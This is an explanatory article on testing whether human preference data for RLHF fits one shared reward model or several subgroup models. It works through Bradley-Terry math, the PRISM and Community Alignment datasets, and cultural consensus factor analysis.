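# Testing whether human preference data fits one reward model or several subgroup models

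## What it means for preference data to fit one reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of its answers. A developer shows a person (the annotator) a prompt with two responses (the item) and asks which response is better. From many such choices, the developer fits a reward model, a function that gives each response to a prompt a single score, and then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. Developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's choices, which assumes that the annotators share one scale of better and worse. Whether a given dataset fits that assumption can be tested statistically, and the result helps determine whether some groups of annotators need their own reward models.

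### From choices to a trained language model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect human choices and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. It is used largely for style and other preferences that are hard to write down, and people can be expected to differ on these.

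A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores with choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, give it in this form:

P(annotator chooses A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here x is the prompt and r is the reward function. The log-odds of choosing response A over response B equal A's reward minus B's. Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue, A explains it in three paragraphs, and B does it in one sentence. If r assigns 1.2 to A and 0.4 to B, the difference is 0.8, the odds are e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1, and the probability of choosing A is 0.69. Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the probability at 0.69, so we can infer only differences in reward from choices.

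Fitting means searching for the r that makes the observed choices most probable. The loss for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 0.37 if the annotator took A and 1.17 if the annotator took B. Training lowers the average loss. In practice r is a pretrained language model whose output layer the developer has replaced with one that produces a single number.

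Two quite different populations can produce the 0.69. In the first, each of 100 annotators has a 69% chance of choosing the long answer. In the second, 69 people always choose the long answer and 31 always choose the short one. Distinguishing them takes a second item of the same kind, because one answer from each person fits both populations equally well. Someone who chose the short answer the first time has a 31% chance of choosing it again in the first population and a 100% chance in the second. Every test of the single-model assumption relies in some way on how choices correlate across items.

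Once the developer has r, the last step trains the language model to give high-reward responses more often, with a penalty, weighted by a number τ, for moving away from the starting model. Liu and colleagues derive in the survey that the ideal result multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/τ), up to a normalising constant. If τ is 0.2, for illustration, a reward difference of 0.8 becomes a factor of e^4, about 55. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often, the trained one writes A 55 times as often as B. A 69–31 split among annotators has then become a model that almost always chooses A over B, and the minority can end up with answers it did not want. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but maximises the likelihood of the choices under the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it makes the same assumption about annotators.

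### The single-model claim, stated exactly

Nobody believes that all annotators are equally careful, so the claim worth testing has to leave room for noise. It says that there is one function r such that, for every annotator j and every item,

P(j chooses A over B) = σ(βⱼ · [r(x, A) − r(x, B)]), with βⱼ > 0.

The number βⱼ measures how closely annotator j follows the shared reward. On the blue-sky item, an annotator with β = 3 chooses the long answer with probability 0.92, and one with β = 0.25 chooses it with probability 0.55. Both probabilities are above 0.5 because the long answer has the higher reward. Under the single-model claim, no annotator is more likely than not to choose the lower-reward response on any item.

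Differences in β alone don't justify a second reward model. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) proves that the reward estimate still converges on the true reward, given unlimited random queries to annotators whose β values are positive and finite. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) explains that choices reveal the β values only up to a common scale, because doubling every reward and halving every β leaves all choice probabilities unchanged.

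The condition that β be positive affects whether one reward function can fit annotators who disagree. An annotator with a negative β systematically prefers what the reward function ranks lower, so a single reward function can fit two groups with opposite preferences if β can take either sign. The 2026 survey allows β to be any real number, while Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, restrict it to zero or above. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, saw the effect with synthetic annotators, built so that on 37% of the distinct response pairs one annotator preferred A and another preferred B. One reward direction predicted 89% of held-out choices when personal weights could be positive or negative, but 51%, which is chance, when they had to be non-negative.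 Anyone who reports that one reward function fits should say which signs the weights could take.

β also stands for a particular kind of error. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that the usual treatment takes departures from the reward to be uniform random noise and not systematic bias. Blind guessing and a habit of picking the first response need models of their own.

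### The rival claims, from nearest to farthest

| Claim | Reward that annotator j follows | How two annotators can differ |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function | βⱼ · r, with βⱼ > 0 | One is noisier than the other, by the same factor on every item |
| Same direction, different strength | βⱼ · r, where βⱼ changes with the kind of prompt | Each is the more decisive one on some topics |
| Shared components | wⱼ₁b₁ + wⱼ₂b₂ + … | They weigh the same qualities differently and can choose opposite responses |
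| A few subgroups | The r of j's own subgroup | They belong to different camps; within a camp only noise differs |
| Unrelated individuals | A separate rⱼ for each person | In any way at all |

An annotator who is more decisive about everything may have stronger feelings or may pay closer attention. We can't tell which from their choices, but the single-model claim is compatible with both. Decisiveness becomes a rival explanation only when it varies with the subject. The 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues gives each annotator a separate β for each category of prompt, because someone can be reliable about economics and unreliable about music. One r still puts every pair of responses in the right order for everyone, but the assumption that an annotator is equally reliable on all items fails, and several of the tests rely on that assumption.

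Opposite choices first become possible when users weight shared reward components differently. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) writes each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few base reward functions. Suppose the components are detail and brevity, and the long blue-sky answer beats the short one by 1 on detail and loses by 1 on brevity. For an annotator with weights 0.7 and 0.3, the net difference is +0.4, so they choose the long answer 60% of the time. For one with weights 0.3 and 0.7, it is −0.4, so they choose the long answer 40% of the time. Both annotators value detail and brevity, so they favor the same response when it is better on both. *LoRe* (2025) uses the same form, with each user's weights non-negative and summing to one. Eldagla and colleagues split the weights into a part common to the population and a personal departure from it. Setting every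 departure to zero recovers the single model, so the single-model claim can be tested against the alternative on the same data.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, represent subgroups as a mixture of K Bradley-Terry models, each with its own reward function. They prove that when preferences come from such a mixture, a single model has an error that no amount of data or flexibility removes. The error grows with the spread between the groups' choice probabilities. If two equally sized groups choose A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the best a single model can do is predict 0.5, which gives an average log loss of 0.69 per choice. A model that knows the annotator's group has an average loss of 0.33. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an everyday example in which one user wants a formal reply, another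 wants a casual one, and the shared reward model rates the two about equally.

In the mixture of Shen and colleagues, each single choice has its own hidden "subpopulation" label, whose probabilities depend on the prompt. The same person may therefore count as one type on a medical question and another on a poem. A mixture that fits well does not establish that the annotators form subgroups, meaning sets of people who remain grouped together from item to item.

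At the opposite extreme from a single shared model, *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate Bradley-Terry reward model to each user's comparisons. This can represent any user's preferences, but one user's choices don't help predict another's, so each user has to supply enough data to fit their own model.

The other claims are all special cases of the component formula. With one component and positive weights, it is the single-model claim. It describes subgroups if every annotator puts full weight on one component, and unrelated individuals if there are as many components as annotators. It describes strength that varies by topic if each component is r restricted to one topic. Evidence against one reward function is therefore not by itself evidence for subgroups, because tastes may vary gradually between annotators without forming distinct groups.

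### Disagreement that only resembles a subgroup difference

A single reward function can produce a lot of disagreement, so a high disagreement rate alone is not evidence against one. If the reward difference on an item is 2, each annotator with β = 1 chooses the better response with probability 0.88, and four such annotators will fail to be unanimous 40% of the time (1 − 0.88⁴ − 0.12⁴). *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found disagreement on about 39% of the items in MultiPref, which has four annotators per item, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. The comparison is rough because annotators could express ties and the count left out items where preferences were only slight.

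Zhang and colleagues read 100 items from MultiPref and 100 from HelpSteer2 on which annotators disagreed. They identified ten causes of disagreement and grouped them into four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. An item could have several causes. Verbosity was the most common, affecting 38% of these items in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Format accounted for 20% and 32%, underspecified prompts for 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses for 14% and 24%. They concluded that taste or interpretation influenced over 75% of the disagreements. They also trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref's majority labels, and these models favoured their chosen response about as strongly when annotators disagreed (0.80 on average) as when they agreed (0.79). Training on every individual label instead lowered both figures to about 0.67.

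The taxonomy sorts items rather than people, so the finding that verbosity divides annotators on 38% of contested items does not show that the same annotators want short answers each time. For example, one MultiPref prompt asks whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. If a subgroup difference explained the disagreement, the annotators who chose the 53-word answer would choose it again next week, and as a group they would also choose the short answer on other prompts. Disagreements that only look like subgroup differences fail at least one of these conditions.

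An annotator who misjudges a response by mistake generally won't repeat the mistake when scoring it again. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, for cases where one annotator had scored the same exchange more than once. In one case, the response merely echoed the prompt, and the annotator scored it 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. The 47 probably reflects careless reading.

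People also judge near-ties inconsistently, even when they make no mistake. Another PRISM annotator scored a stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. That person's choice between two such greetings will be close to random. With a reward difference of 0.1, four annotators with exactly the same taste disagree on 87% of items. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides direct evidence from a small study. Ten participants repeated their judgments after three days, and their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the model tests used only the "much better" ones.

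When a prompt is ambiguous, an annotator may well make the same choice again, yet that choice may not predict their preferences on other prompts. In HelpSteer2, the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" has one response that describes the database software in the first person and another that displays a command prompt. Annotators who disagree over these responses have interpreted the request differently, and there is little reason to expect them to split the same way on a question about necklaces.

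One person's preferences can change with context. The same PRISM annotator scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer seemed balanced one time and evasive the other, depending on which consideration was foremost in the annotator's mind. Such a person has two real preferences and would look like a member of two subgroups.

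Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 such cases of repeated scoring and judged that 57% involved no preference at all and 32% involved a preference formed on the spot. They had selected these cases for a gap of at least 15 points, so the percentages don't measure how common the problem is. A better measure is the share of near-identical exchange pairs with a gap that large, which was 136 of 683, or about one in five.

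Annotators who interpret the instructions differently can pass every part of the test for subgroups. Some may take "helpful" to mean informative and others to mean emotionally supportive. If both groups apply their reading consistently, their choices will repeat, carry over and cluster. Judged by their choices alone, they are subgroups with different reward functions. But Ghafouri and colleagues would have the developer rewrite the instructions instead of building two models. The developer has to interview annotators or ask them about the criteria to find out which remedy is right.

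### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether one reward model fits the choices depends on the dataset and the model's formula, and one model can fail to fit them even when everyone wants the same things. Annotators may favour whichever response comes first, or the features behind r may be too poor to express what people care about. Liu and colleagues (2024) warn that such poor features can systematically bias the estimated reward.

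Whether people form subgroups is a separate question from whether one reward model fits their choices. A single model can fail because tastes vary smoothly across people, without any subgroups, and it can do very well even when subgroups exist. For example, if two equally large groups choose opposite responses on 5% of items, agree on the rest, and never choose by mistake, one shared model gets only 2.5% of choices wrong.

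Whether separate models are worth having depends on how much data each group supplies and what the developer wants the models for. When Eldagla and colleagues removed the personal part of their fitted rewards on Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, held-out accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. They also found no reliable gain from the personal part on PRISM. They note that this does not prove individual preferences are absent, since they could have missed preferences that are weaker or that their representation does not capture. Such a null result is evidence against building personal models in that way from that data, but it leaves open whether subgroups exist.

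People who expect differences also disagree about what to do about them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) treats disagreement as signal and recommends looking for clusters of users in it. Ghafouri and colleagues want to know first whether the annotators have stable preferences to personalise, which seems the right order, given how often people in PRISM contradicted themselves. Before either of these steps, Liu and colleagues ask in the survey whether the target should be an average, a subgroup's reward, a personal reward or some robust compromise. Developers who keep one model still face this choice, because a pooled score partly reflects how they sampled the annotators, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes. If a developer recruits 80 people who always want the long answer and 20 who always want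 the short one, the pooled reward difference is ln 4, about 1.4. With 50 of each, the difference is zero, even though no one's preferences have changed.

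## What a dataset must record before the question can be tested

Suppose 70% of annotators choose response A over response B with probability 0.95, and the other 30% choose A with probability 0.05. Overall, A wins 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68 of the choices, the same share as if every annotator chose A with probability 0.68. Without a record of who made each choice, a developer cannot tell the divided population from the uniform one, however many choices the dataset contains.

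*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists HH, Anthropic's well-known older dataset of preferences on helpfulness and harmlessness, as having 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, with one annotator per prompt and no breakdown by annotator.

### Asking the same person twice

Asking each person the same question twice separates the two populations. In the divided population, a person gives the same answer both times with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, whether they favour A or B. In the uniform population, that probability is 0.68² + 0.32² = 0.565. A hundred people are plenty to see the difference, since the share giving the same answer twice in the uniform population would nearly always fall between 0.47 and 0.66.

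Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version. They compare how often two people disagree on an item with how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. In the divided population these rates are 43.5% and 9.5%. The 34-point gap is half of what they call persistent disagreement, the variance in people's stable leanings. In the uniform population both rates are 43.5%, so the gap is zero.

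Repeats can't distinguish an annotator who has no preference but must choose from one with a weak, noisy preference. With a pooled rate of 0.68, up to 64% of the answers could be forced choices of this kind, according to a bound derived by Saravanan and colleagues. Only a "no preference" option reveals how many there are.

Persistent disagreement can occur even under a single reward model, because careful and careless annotators also differ persistently. But a single model limits how often people can repeat their answers. If everyone shares one reward function, each person chooses the better response with some probability p between 0.5 and 1. They repeat their answer with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never more than p in that range. Averaged over people, the match rate therefore cannot exceed the pooled rate of choosing the better response, which is 0.68 in the example. A match rate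 of 0.62 would indicate that people differ but would still be consistent with a single model, whereas a rate of 0.905 is far above the limit and rules it out.

This reasoning assumes that annotators judge the item afresh the second time. If they remember their first answer, they will repeat it for that reason alone, so the repeat should come much later. The two responses should also swap places, or a habit of picking the first one will look like a firm preference. A single repeated item can't distinguish two separate groups from a gradual range of preferences, since either can produce the same rate of matching answers.

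### What pooled choices can still reveal

With three responses to a prompt, pooled choices sometimes show that a single Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Suppose response A is accurate and friendly, B is accurate and curt, and C is inaccurate and curt. Half the annotators care only about friendliness, so for them A's reward is 4 higher than B's, and B and C have equal rewards. The other half care only about accuracy, so for them A and B have equal rewards, and B's is 4 higher than C's. For all annotators, A's reward is 4 higher than C's.

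A reward gap of 4 means a choice probability of 0.982, and a gap of 0 means 0.5. The pooled rates are:

- A over B: (0.982 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.741, log-odds 1.05
- B over C: (0.5 + 0.982) / 2 = 0.741, log-odds 1.05
- A over C: 0.982, log-odds 4.0

Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds are differences in reward, so the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to the log-odds of A over C. In the mixture they add up to 2.1, which would mean A beats C 89% of the time instead of the actual 98%. The sum is wrong for the mixture even though it is right within each half, where it is 4 + 0 or 0 + 4.

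A population with no subgroups can produce the same three rates. Suppose everyone has the same reward function, with A one unit above B and B one unit above C, and the probability of choosing the better response starts at 0.5 for equal rewards and rises by 0.241 for each unit of difference in reward. The rates are again 0.741, 0.741 and 0.982. The Bradley-Terry model's only error here is the shape of its curve, since everyone does share one reward function.

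Additivity also fails when annotators differ in how carefully they judge. If the one-unit gaps and the Bradley-Terry curve stay the same, but half the annotators have β = 3 and half have β = 0.25, the pooled log-odds are 1.14 for A over B, 1.14 for B over C, and 1.45 for A over C, instead of the 2.28 that additivity requires. The single-model claim explicitly allows such differences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a 2026 theoretical survey, describes another cause. People's preferences can run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) when different attributes dominate different comparisons.

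Passing the check is not conclusive either. If two equal halves of the population have exactly opposite rewards, every pooled rate is 0.5 and every log-odds is zero. These zeros add up consistently, so the data passes even though the population is as divided as possible. The check can't be run on a dataset with only one pair of responses per prompt, because each prompt has a single log-odds and some reward gap will fit any rate.

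A developer might also try to recover the subgroups from pooled choices. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, a 2022 paper, sets out this problem for two Bradley-Terry populations. With n responses, there are n(n − 1)/2 pooled rates and 2n − 1 unknowns: n − 1 reward gaps for each group, plus the groups' relative size. Four responses give six rates for seven unknowns, which is too few rates to recover the groups. Five give ten rates for nine unknowns, so recovery is conceivable if people compare every pair.

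In a toy experiment with two annotators, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered both people's preferences without identifiers, but this relied on assuming the correct number of annotators and the correct model of how they chose. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with anonymous data, no estimator that minimises an average loss, as most training methods do, can reliably learn how much rewards vary between people. Pairs of choices marked as coming from the same person are enough to overcome this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* says that rankings of three or more responses are necessary where the data would otherwise be single pairwise choices. Such rankings presumably help for the same reason, since each contains several choices by one person.

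### What each test needs

The first requirement is therefore an annotator identifier. It can be a pseudonym, as long as it links all of one person's choices.

Several people also need to judge the same items. Otherwise, a developer can compare two annotators only through features of the responses, such as length or tone. If the model then fits badly, the cause may be the choice of features rather than differences between the annotators.

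When people judge the same item more than once, a developer can measure how much of the disagreement between them comes from individuals answering inconsistently. Without repeats, the developer has to infer each person's consistency from their choices on other items, which requires a model of how those items relate.

Each person must also make enough choices. Suppose one group picks the warmer response 60% of the time and another picks it 40%. If we assign each annotator to a group by the majority of their choices, we will be right about 81% of the time with 19 choices, the median in PRISM, and 95% with 67, the median in Community Alignment. If only a fifth of the comparisons involve warmth, these figures drop to about 65% and 77%.

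| Test | What the data must contain |
|---|---|
| Additivity of pooled log-odds | Three or more responses to a prompt and many choices on each pair; no identifiers |
| Consistency on repeated items | Identifiers; the same items shown to the same people again |
| Factor analysis of annotators | Identifiers; enough items in common between annotators to fill the agreement matrix |
| Comparison of groups named in advance | A group label for every choice; items that all groups judged; identifiers, so that one person's 50 choices don't count as 50 people |
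| Search for hidden subgroups | Identifiers; many choices per person; shared items or a model that links different items |
| Prediction of held-out choices | Identifiers; enough choices per person to train on some and hold back others |

All of these tests also need responses that differ in ways people care about, because without that variety, people with different preferences can appear to agree. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that appeals to faith and others a secular one, but if every candidate reply is secular, no annotator can express a preference for the religious one. Candidate responses commonly lack this variety. Across a set of everyday prompts, four ordinary samples from a language model included a response expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average. When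 the researchers asked a model to write several responses representing diverse values at once, the figure rose to 60%.

### PRISM: many people, few shared items

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values and was then asked to hold six conversations: two on anything, two on something that mattered to them and two on something controversial. Participants wrote their own prompts. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the opening prompt, and the participant scored each response with a slider that recorded a number from 1 to 100. The top-scoring model continued the conversation, giving two responses at each turn.

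A pseudonymous identifier links every score to the person's profile. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it in *PRISM-X* to bring back 530 of the participants two years later and connect their new judgments to their old ones. The returning participants wrote new prompts and compared different models, so the follow-up adds more judgments from each of them but doesn't repeat the original items.

PRISM has too few shared items. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues found only 40 cases in which two or more people had scored the same response to the same prompt. In 26 of these, only two people had scored the response, and many of the 40 were greetings. Fourteen participants, half of them religious and half not, asked whether God exists, but they mostly saw different answers. Because people chose their own topics, a difference between two groups' scores may also reflect what they asked about.

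In 44 cases, one person scored an identical response twice, and the two scores differed by an average of 5.8 points. When different people scored the same response, the average range was 35.4 points. The duplicates arose when two models gave the same text in a single turn, so the smaller gap shows how precisely people can place a slider within one turn. It is little evidence of whether they would give the same score next week, so the comparison is not strong evidence of persistent disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues found much larger gaps when people returned to near-identical exchanges, which is a better guide to how stable scores are over time.

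PRISM's histories are also short, with a median of six conversations per participant. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) estimated how much weight each participant gave to features such as length and formatting. Participants differed stably in several of these weights, most clearly for length. But when each person's weights were estimated separately from two random halves of their conversations, the estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. Simulated participants with stable differences of the estimated size gave similarly low correlations. A median of six conversations can therefore be enough to detect that preferences vary across 1,396 people, but far too few to estimate any one person's preferences.

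### Community Alignment: more overlap, longer histories

Zhang, Milli and colleagues designed Community Alignment partly to fill these gaps. It contains 233,319 judgments by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each judgment, an annotator picked the best of four responses, with instructions to rely only on personal opinion. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 judgments, compared with 6 and 19 in PRISM.

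Annotators began with prompts that the researchers supplied and moved on to their own. For each of 2,582 supplied prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses. That makes at least 25,820 judgments on shared items, or 11% of the total, and an average of at least seven per annotator. Later turns are not shared, because annotators wrote their own follow-ups. Ten judgments per item give a rough idea of how people split on it, but two annotators chosen at random may have few items in common. Building an agreement matrix would therefore start with finding sets of annotators who judged the same items.

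Choosing one response out of four yields three preference pairs, but all three come from a single decision, so the number of pairs can overstate the evidence. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, obtain 137,000 pairs from 45,800 turns in the balanced English part of the dataset. They also noticed that annotators with at most a secondary education came almost entirely from a second recruitment wave, so an apparent difference between education groups could be a difference between the waves.

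The same paper by Zhang, Milli and colleagues contains a separate survey that comes closer to having everyone rate everything. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the five countries, 15,000 in all. Each respondent judged 20 of 60 fixed prompts, each with four responses, so about 1,000 people per country judged each set. This gives a country's choice rates to within about three percentage points, which is excellent for comparing groups named in advance but much less useful for finding hidden ones, because two respondents share fewer than seven sets on average. The researchers picked responses that differ in the values they express, so the splits may be wider than on ordinary responses. They also had the responses translated into the local languages, so comparisons between countries assume that translation didn't change their meaning.

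None of the three designs includes planned repeats. Community Alignment did use attention tests, in which only one response was relevant to the prompt, but an annotator can pass those and still choose differently when shown the same two sensible responses again. Having 1,000 annotators each judge five earlier items again, with the responses in a different order, would add only 5,000 judgments, about 2% of the size of Community Alignment.

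## Factor analysis of annotators and the test for a single answer key

If all annotators share one reward function, every item has a response that each of them is more likely than not to choose, unless the two responses have exactly the same reward. The list of those responses is the annotators' answer key. The developer doesn't have this key and must infer from the choices alone whether it exists, when some annotators follow it more closely than others. Anthropologists face the same problem when they ask villagers which diseases are contagious without knowing the local answers or which villagers know them.

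*Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed a solution that became known as cultural consensus theory. People who know a subject tend to agree with each other about it, while people who are guessing agree with others only by chance, so how often someone agrees with the rest indicates how much they know, even without an answer sheet. The paper cites a study of the Aguaruna, an Amazonian people, in which informants named the manioc plants in a garden. Those who agreed most with others were also the most consistent when asked again. If that holds for preferences too, agreement between annotators can partly make up for the repeated items that preference datasets lack.

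The theory rests on three assumptions:

- **Common truth.** Each item has one key answer, and it applies to everybody.
- **Local independence.** Once the key and people's competence are given, one answer carries no information about another.
- **Item homogeneity.** A person's competence is the same on every item.

Romney and colleagues built the theory for shared knowledge and wrote that "preference" data would need other kinds of models. A developer can still use the theory to test whether annotators share an answer key, because violations of its assumptions usually show up in the results. But a low competence score, which on a geography quiz would mean that a student knows little geography, may here mean that an annotator is careless or wants something different from the majority.

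A single answer key is also a weaker condition than a single reward function. The key records only which response is preferred, not by how much, so two groups can share a key even if one has a strong preference on an item and the other has a weak one.

### How agreement reveals competence

Suppose annotator i knows the key answer to an item with probability Dᵢ and otherwise picks one of the two responses at random. Annotator j does the same with probability Dⱼ. Their answers can match in several ways:

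- Both know the answer, with probability DᵢDⱼ.
- One knows it and the other guesses it, with probability Dᵢ(1 − Dⱼ)/2 + Dⱼ(1 − Dᵢ)/2.
- Both guess, and they guess alike, with probability (1 − Dᵢ)(1 − Dⱼ)/2.

Most of the terms cancel in the sum, which leaves a match rate M of DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/2. Rearranging gives

2M − 1 = DᵢDⱼ

The left side is the match rate corrected for chance. It is 0 for two people who match half the time, as they would if both chose at random, and 1 for two people who always match. With L options instead of two, the corrected value is (LM − 1)/(L − 1), which would be (4M − 1)/3 for the four-way choices in Community Alignment.

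Three annotators are enough to solve for everyone's competence. If annotators 1 and 2 match on 70% of items, 1 and 3 on 74%, and 2 and 3 on 65%, the corrected values are 0.40, 0.48 and 0.30. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives D₁² = 0.64, so D₁ is 0.8, D₂ is 0.5 and D₃ is 0.6. With 41 annotators there are 820 equations, one for each pair, and only 41 unknowns. The extra equations make a test possible, because a single set of competences satisfies all 820, apart from sampling error, if everyone follows one key, but usually no set does if there are two.

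Annotators don't have to literally guess for this to work. An annotator who chooses the better response with probability 0.88 does so as often as someone who knows the answer with probability 0.76 and otherwise flips a coin. Under the Bradley-Terry model, competence D equals 2σ(βd) − 1, where d is the reward difference. Competence is therefore constant across items only if the reward differences are all the same size, and in real comparisons they aren't.

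### The procedure

The developer codes each choice as +1 for response A and −1 for response B, keeping each label with the same response regardless of screen position. For each pair of annotators, the developer multiplies their codes on every shared item and averages the products. This average is the pair's entry in the agreement matrix and equals 2M − 1, where M is the fraction of shared items on which they chose the same response.

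The precision of a cell depends on how many items the pair shares. If the true value is 0.4, the standard error is about 0.13 with 50 shared items and 0.35 with seven. A single cell based on seven items is almost uninformative, but thousands of them together can still show a pattern.

The factor analysis then finds one loading per annotator such that the product of any two annotators' loadings is as close as possible to their corrected agreement. If there is one key, the loadings are the competences. Romney and colleagues used a method that ignores the diagonal of the matrix, because people always match themselves, whatever their competence. A second factor accounts for as much as possible of the agreement left over from the first, and so on. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the matrix the factor accounts for. Many factor analyses then rotate the factors, mixing them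 to make them easier to interpret. The developer should skip this step because it would spread the shared key over several factors.

Romney and colleagues then check two features of the result. The first factor should account for several times as much variance as the second, with the rest small and tapering off slowly, and all loadings on the first factor should be positive. They gave no exact ratio, but many researchers have since adopted 3 to 1. *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh* applies both that threshold and the sign check. Because a factor's overall sign is arbitrary, loadings that are all negative also pass, but mixed signs suggest that there may not be a single answer key.

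If the data pass, the developer can recover the key by a weighted vote. With two options, the vote of a person with competence D gets the weight ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)]. This is 2.2 for a competence of 0.8 and 0.4 for a competence of 0.2, so one annotator at 0.8 outvotes five at 0.2. This weighting makes sense for plant names, but for preferences it gives more influence to people whose tastes are close to the majority's.

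### What happened with students and with diseases

Romney and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers they knew. They gave 41 students 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge and analysed the agreement matrix without using the answer sheet. The first five eigenvalues were 13.95, 2.71, 2.28, 2.06 and 1.96, so the first was 5.1 times the second, and all loadings on the first factor were positive. Competence averaged 0.54 when estimated from agreement and 0.49 when calculated from the students' actual scores, and the two measures correlated at 0.93.

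The weighted vote got 39 of the 40 questions right. On the other, most students wrongly believed that an actor named Burton had played Spartacus. With only four of the students, two of them weak, it still got 37 right. The method recovers what a group believes, whether or not it is true, and preferences have no answer sheet against which to check the majority.

The researchers also analysed data from a town in Guatemala, where residents had classified 27 diseases. When 24 people judged which diseases were contagious, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%. Average competence was 0.82. When 23 people judged which diseases called for hot or cold medicines, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the loadings were negative. The researchers found no dominant factor even when they reanalysed only the 12 people with positive loadings. They concluded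 that these people had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold treatment.

That conclusion may have been too strong. Mueller and Veinott (2008), in *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, fitted a model that allows several answer keys and found two groups in the same data. The groups agreed on about half of the diseases. On the others, one group tended to prescribe hot treatments for contagious diseases, while the other tended to prescribe cold ones. A failed consensus test can mean that there are several keys or that there is none, and the eigenvalues of the first analysis don't show which.

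### How separate groups can pass the 3-to-1 rule

Suppose N annotators are split into two equal groups. Every annotator has competence D, and the groups' answer keys agree on a share p of the items. Two members of the same group have a corrected agreement of D². Two members of different groups have a corrected agreement of pD² − (1 − p)D² = (2p − 1)D², because their corrected agreement is −D² on the items where their keys differ.

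This matrix has two factors. On one, everybody has the same loading, and its eigenvalue is N times the average of the two agreement values, or NpD². On the other, the groups have loadings of opposite sign, and its eigenvalue is N(1 − p)D². When p is more than a half, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is

p / (1 − p)

N and D cancel, so apart from sampling error the ratio depends only on how much the keys overlap. At p = 0.75 it is exactly 3. Two equal groups that want different responses on a quarter of all items can therefore pass the test for a single key. They also pass the check on signs, because all their loadings are positive. Even if these annotators never made mistakes, a single key would get one choice in eight wrong.

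The calculation works in the same way for groups of unequal size:

| Population | Eigenvalue ratio | Loadings on the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups, keys differ on 5% of items | 19 to 1 | All positive |
| Equal groups, keys differ on 20% | 4 to 1 | All positive |
| Equal groups, keys differ on 25% | 3 to 1 | All positive |
| Equal groups, keys differ on 50% | 1 to 1 | No dominant factor |
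| Equal groups, keys differ on every item | No second factor | Half positive, half negative |
| 10% minority, key differs on 20% of items | 15 to 1 | All positive, the minority's lower |
| 10% minority, key unrelated to the majority's | 9 to 1 | The minority's near zero |
| 25% minority, key unrelated to the majority's | 3 to 1 | The minority's near zero |

If the minority's answer key is unrelated to the majority's, the two keys match on half the items, as two lists of coin flips would, so the corrected agreement between the groups is zero. The eigenvalues are then proportional to the group sizes, or 0.9 to 0.1 for a 10% minority. Because the minority's loadings are near zero, its members look like people who click at random, and the weighted vote gives them almost no weight.

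But members of a minority agree with each other more often than people who click at random. Two minority members who each have a competence of 0.7 match on about 75% of items, compared with 50% for two random clickers. A developer who removes annotators with low loadings to improve data quality, without checking whether those annotators agree with each other, risks deleting a subgroup.

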